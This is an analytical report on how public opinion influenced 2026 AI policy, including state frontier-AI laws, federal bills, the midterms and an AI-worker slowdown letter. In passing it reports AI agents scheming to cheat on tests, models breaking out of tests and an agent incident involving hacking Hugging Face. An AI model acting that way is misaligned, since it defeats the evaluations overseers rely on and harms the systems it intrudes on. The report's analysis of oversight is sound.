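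Anthis and colleagues accept part of the objection. They note that people who are not in the room cannot reconsider their beliefs, and they recommend using agents to supplement human participation, not replace it. In their experiment, people's budgets still changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent represented them, compared with 15.4 when they took part themselves. Some of that change may be random, because people often answer slightly differently when asked the same question twice.

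The objection is strongest if agents replace an assembly that would otherwise have met. But most people will never be invited to one, and an agent might give them more influence than they have now. That depends on someone making sure the agents represent people fairly. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

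Questions about controlling AI raise a further problem, because people would be relying on AI systems to argue about limits on AI systems. All eight researchers behind the proposal list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and a Google model wrote the draft policies. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's own leanings during a debate. If a million agents ran on the same model, they could all make the same mistake. To check for this, organisers could invite a random sample of the people the agents represent, let them study and discuss the same question in person, and see whether they reach the same policy.

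## Whether public opinion has influenced laws and AI companies

Himmelreich and others who see no need for new forms of participation argue that elections and legislatures already give the public a say over AI. By December 2026, three American states had passed safety laws for frontier AI, members of Congress had proposed stronger ones, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked the government for a way to slow development. These steps broadly match what most Americans tell pollsters, but legislators and companies may have been listening to experts or lobbyists who wanted the same thing.

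In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average Americans often got the policies they wanted, but mostly when wealthier people wanted them too. Other researchers have disputed their methods, but a policy that matches public opinion still doesn't necessarily result from it. The evidence of influence would be stronger if a politician or company changed course after opinion changed, or gave voters as the reason.

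### What the state laws require

The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A safety framework is a company's own plan for testing its models and managing severe risks.

| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
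| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or risk a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

These laws mainly give outsiders more information, and companies still decide what to build and how fast. Most Americans say they want safety standards that companies do not set themselves. Companies write their own frameworks, so Illinois's audits come closest to what most Americans say they want.

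California offers a rough test of public influence because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed another, SB 53, in September 2025. Pew's national figures for concern about AI were almost identical in August 2024 and June 2025, so a change in general opinion is unlikely to explain the different outcomes. A simpler explanation is that SB 53 required much less of companies, though public concern may have helped keep the subject under discussion after the veto.

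The laws' main sponsors have described their motive as protecting the public. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, began with how to "best protect the public" and pointed to reports of AI agents hacking companies and scheming to cheat on tests. They cited no polls or demands from constituents. Because they expected the technology to move faster than governments, they called on AI companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development that third parties could verify. They did not offer this as a substitute for legislation, but it would mean protecting the public through a limit that the companies negotiated among themselves.

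### What members of Congress have proposed

None of the four main federal proposals is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three in the table.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Have independent organisations evaluate advanced models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
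| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer | Put government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development |

The first three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Because the president appoints the Commerce Secretary, voters would influence the regulator's decisions mainly through presidential elections. Only the SAFE AI Act and the ban directly address the pace of development, and most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

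People who support a ban in polls may not support this proposed one. It would cover systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, according to the sponsors' summary reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But the survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, which is a higher bar than matching them.

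The sponsors credit experts and recent events at least as much as they credit voters. Senator Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) urges Congress to heed AI experts and industry executives. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that Americans are "rightly concerned", but she also mentions models that break out of tests, and Beyer cites incidents and expert warnings. These statements are weak evidence about whether public opinion influenced the sponsors, since politicians like to say they are following the experts and seldom admit to following polls.

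A bill's timing can also mislead readers about what prompted it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their shutdown bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. The original FRONTIER Act appeared the same day, but a draft had been public since early June, so it was not a response to the incident. Even the shutdown bill is a poor match for the incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas this incident began in a test of an unreleased model.

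The federal proposals changed most clearly on state laws. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies develop AI. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, quickly criticised this. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that Congress should not weaken state laws "at a moment of rising public concern". By December, none of the three main regulatory bills overrode stronger state laws.

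Public opinion may have contributed to that change, but there were other influences. The advocacy groups were organised and opposed a specific clause, while few voters have heard of federal pre-emption. Trahan also outlined the new version on 19 November, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress and so had less need to compromise with Republicans.

### AI in the November 2026 elections

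Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, collects polls that seem to conflict about AI's part in the result. In an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena, fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject 10th of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. Yet 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called it a crucial or major factor.

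These results are compatible, because a voter can call many issues major factors but only one the most important. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appeared to have given legislators a mandate on AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which a little over half said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That reading is generous, because voters cited some other issues much more often. In CBS News (2026) exit polls, roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

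An issue can matter to people without changing their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mostly for Republican candidates. The network's analysts described the election as a referendum on President Trump, with the economy as the main complaint. Democrats would probably have gained seats even if AI had not come up in the campaign.

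The questions also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of losing control of superintelligence could give the same answer. Successful candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas campaigned on data centres, so their victories are weak evidence of how voters view loss of control.

Data centres were also the only part of AI that some Americans could vote on directly. Most local measures to restrict them passed, including 21 in Ohio. The measures ranged from outright bans to extra planning approvals. These binding votes give residents far more power than an advisory assembly does, but only over a building and its electricity use, since the company can train the same model elsewhere.

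Even so, politicians and donors seem to have drawn lessons from public opinion. Hashim and colleagues list two articles from a series on the 2028 election. In one, Moran argues that Republicans who want to win should respond to voters' worries about AI. In the other, Trahan argues that Democrats cannot wait until the election to deliver the safeguards voters want. Both already supported regulation, but they evidently expect the argument to persuade colleagues who don't.

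The political networks funded by AI money became more cautious. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the two biggest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections. The Intercept concluded that they cut back after seeing how the public felt about AI and data centres. Leading the Future and Public First, which back opposite sides on regulation, both largely withdrew from general-election races. If fear of voters was the reason, it seems to have affected where both sides spent their money, though not necessarily which laws they wanted.

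### Why popular rules may not become law

Most people who support AI regulation will not vote against a legislator for opposing it. Suppose 210,000 voters in a district favour a safety bill and 90,000 oppose it. If only 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who opposes the bill loses 2,100 votes. If a legislator who supports it could lose 5,000 votes to an industry group's advertisements, opposing the bill is safer, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one.

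Real campaigns are less predictable. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law, lost a primary for the US House after the technology industry spent heavily against him. His loss may discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar laws. But a group closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina who still lost. Money is probably most useful when few people are paying attention, as in a primary or during negotiations over the wording of a bill.

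Democrats will control Congress, but without enough seats to pass a law over the president's objections on their own. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and prefers companies to police themselves. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 if all members vote, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and at least 11 in the Senate. Even ending a filibuster, a delaying tactic in the Senate, takes 60 votes.

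Fear of falling behind China makes those votes harder to win, although it seems to worry politicians more than voters. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that the message "beat China" had not resonated where the party needed it to. A president who believes the US is in a race with China can still veto a bill that most people support.

People who want a law also disagree about which one. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) found opposition to the June draft among industry, civil society and labour groups. Eleven related bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against a single panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers. A poll showing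 80% support for "regulation" would not resolve these disagreements over which law to pass or which committees should handle AI.

The federal government has acted faster without legislation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a shift in official attitudes to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The administration later made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of another. These are the clearest cases of the government slowing frontier AI, and officials were responding to the models' capabilities, not to a change in public opinion.

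Some of these obstacles may weaken. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that she was more optimistic than a year earlier, partly because the public was more engaged and state laws were putting pressure on Congress. Her account suggests that public opinion influences Congress indirectly, through the states. This is plausible, but Purser has an interest in encouraging supporters, and Congress has not yet passed anything.

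### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, which had 1,224 signatures by the following day. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They did not call for the slowdown itself yet.

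The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) linked it to the alarm that followed the admission. But the idea was older, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* notes that Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause. The letter is also about automated research and does not mention hacking. The incident probably persuaded more people to sign a request that some of them already supported.

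The distribution of signatures points to employees' own concern. One early count divided the number of signatories by each company's staff on LinkedIn:

- **Anthropic:** 546 of 5,567 (9.8%)
- **OpenAI:** 350 of 10,473 (3.3%)
- **Google and DeepMind:** 199 of 10,219 (1.9%)

Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI safety, which would explain why a higher share of its staff signed. The incident and public pressure explain the pattern less well. If the incident were the main cause, OpenAI's staff might have been the most likely to sign, since their own agents were responsible, and all three companies faced the same public. The companies may also have differed in how strongly they encouraged staff to sign. Only 4% of the combined workforce signed, which doesn't show what the rest think.

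The letter had support from company leaders as well as employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes critics who suspected established companies of trying to keep out competitors. It also quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as objecting that "They could just stop". His objection is fair when applied to executives but not to most employees, who cannot stop a company by themselves.

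Public hostility could have made executives more willing to endorse the letter, but none of the signatories whose published explanations Mowshowitz quotes gave it as a reason. General concern about AI had also been roughly level since 2023, so it does not explain why the letter came in July 2026. Employees' concern, which the incident made more urgent, is the better-supported explanation.

The letter gives the public a small role. It says that "society at large" may need the option to buy time, but doesn't say who would decide when to use it. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that democratic processes should determine the pace of progress, and that this was impossible unless companies told the public and policymakers more about how they train and use their models.

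Companies have since made some of these decisions themselves. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also proposed a law with independent testing and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts. Amodei did not attribute the delay to public demand, and the public could not require or extend it.

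### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued about whether people should ever give up control voluntarily. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions who said some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake, but noted he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

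Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that AI must be subject to legitimate democratic processes and that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. He accused Axios of confusing government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

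The distinction answers part of the accusation. A hospital that lets software choose drug doses has not given up self-government, and Amodei's remark about life-critical cases can be read as referring to that kind of delegation. But his denial doesn't show what other employees believe, and Mills's anonymous sources don't show how many of them hold the view. Delegating enough tasks could also lead to a loss of control that nobody voted for, if people came to depend on systems they no longer understood.

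Amodei wrote that there should be no single decision-maker. Society, governments, companies and individual consumers would each decide some cases, but he did not say who would decide which. One of the most important cases is how far AI should build its own successors. Amodei favours limits and said that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to do this without meaningful human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* adds that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to delegate that much of the work.

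Public opinion played a visible part in the argument. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed a growing backlash. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating such slogans without doing anything different in their products. He had his own reasons to say this, since he competes with them and his company had gone public only a week earlier. But if he is right, the backlash has so far affected executives' public statements more than their companies' products.
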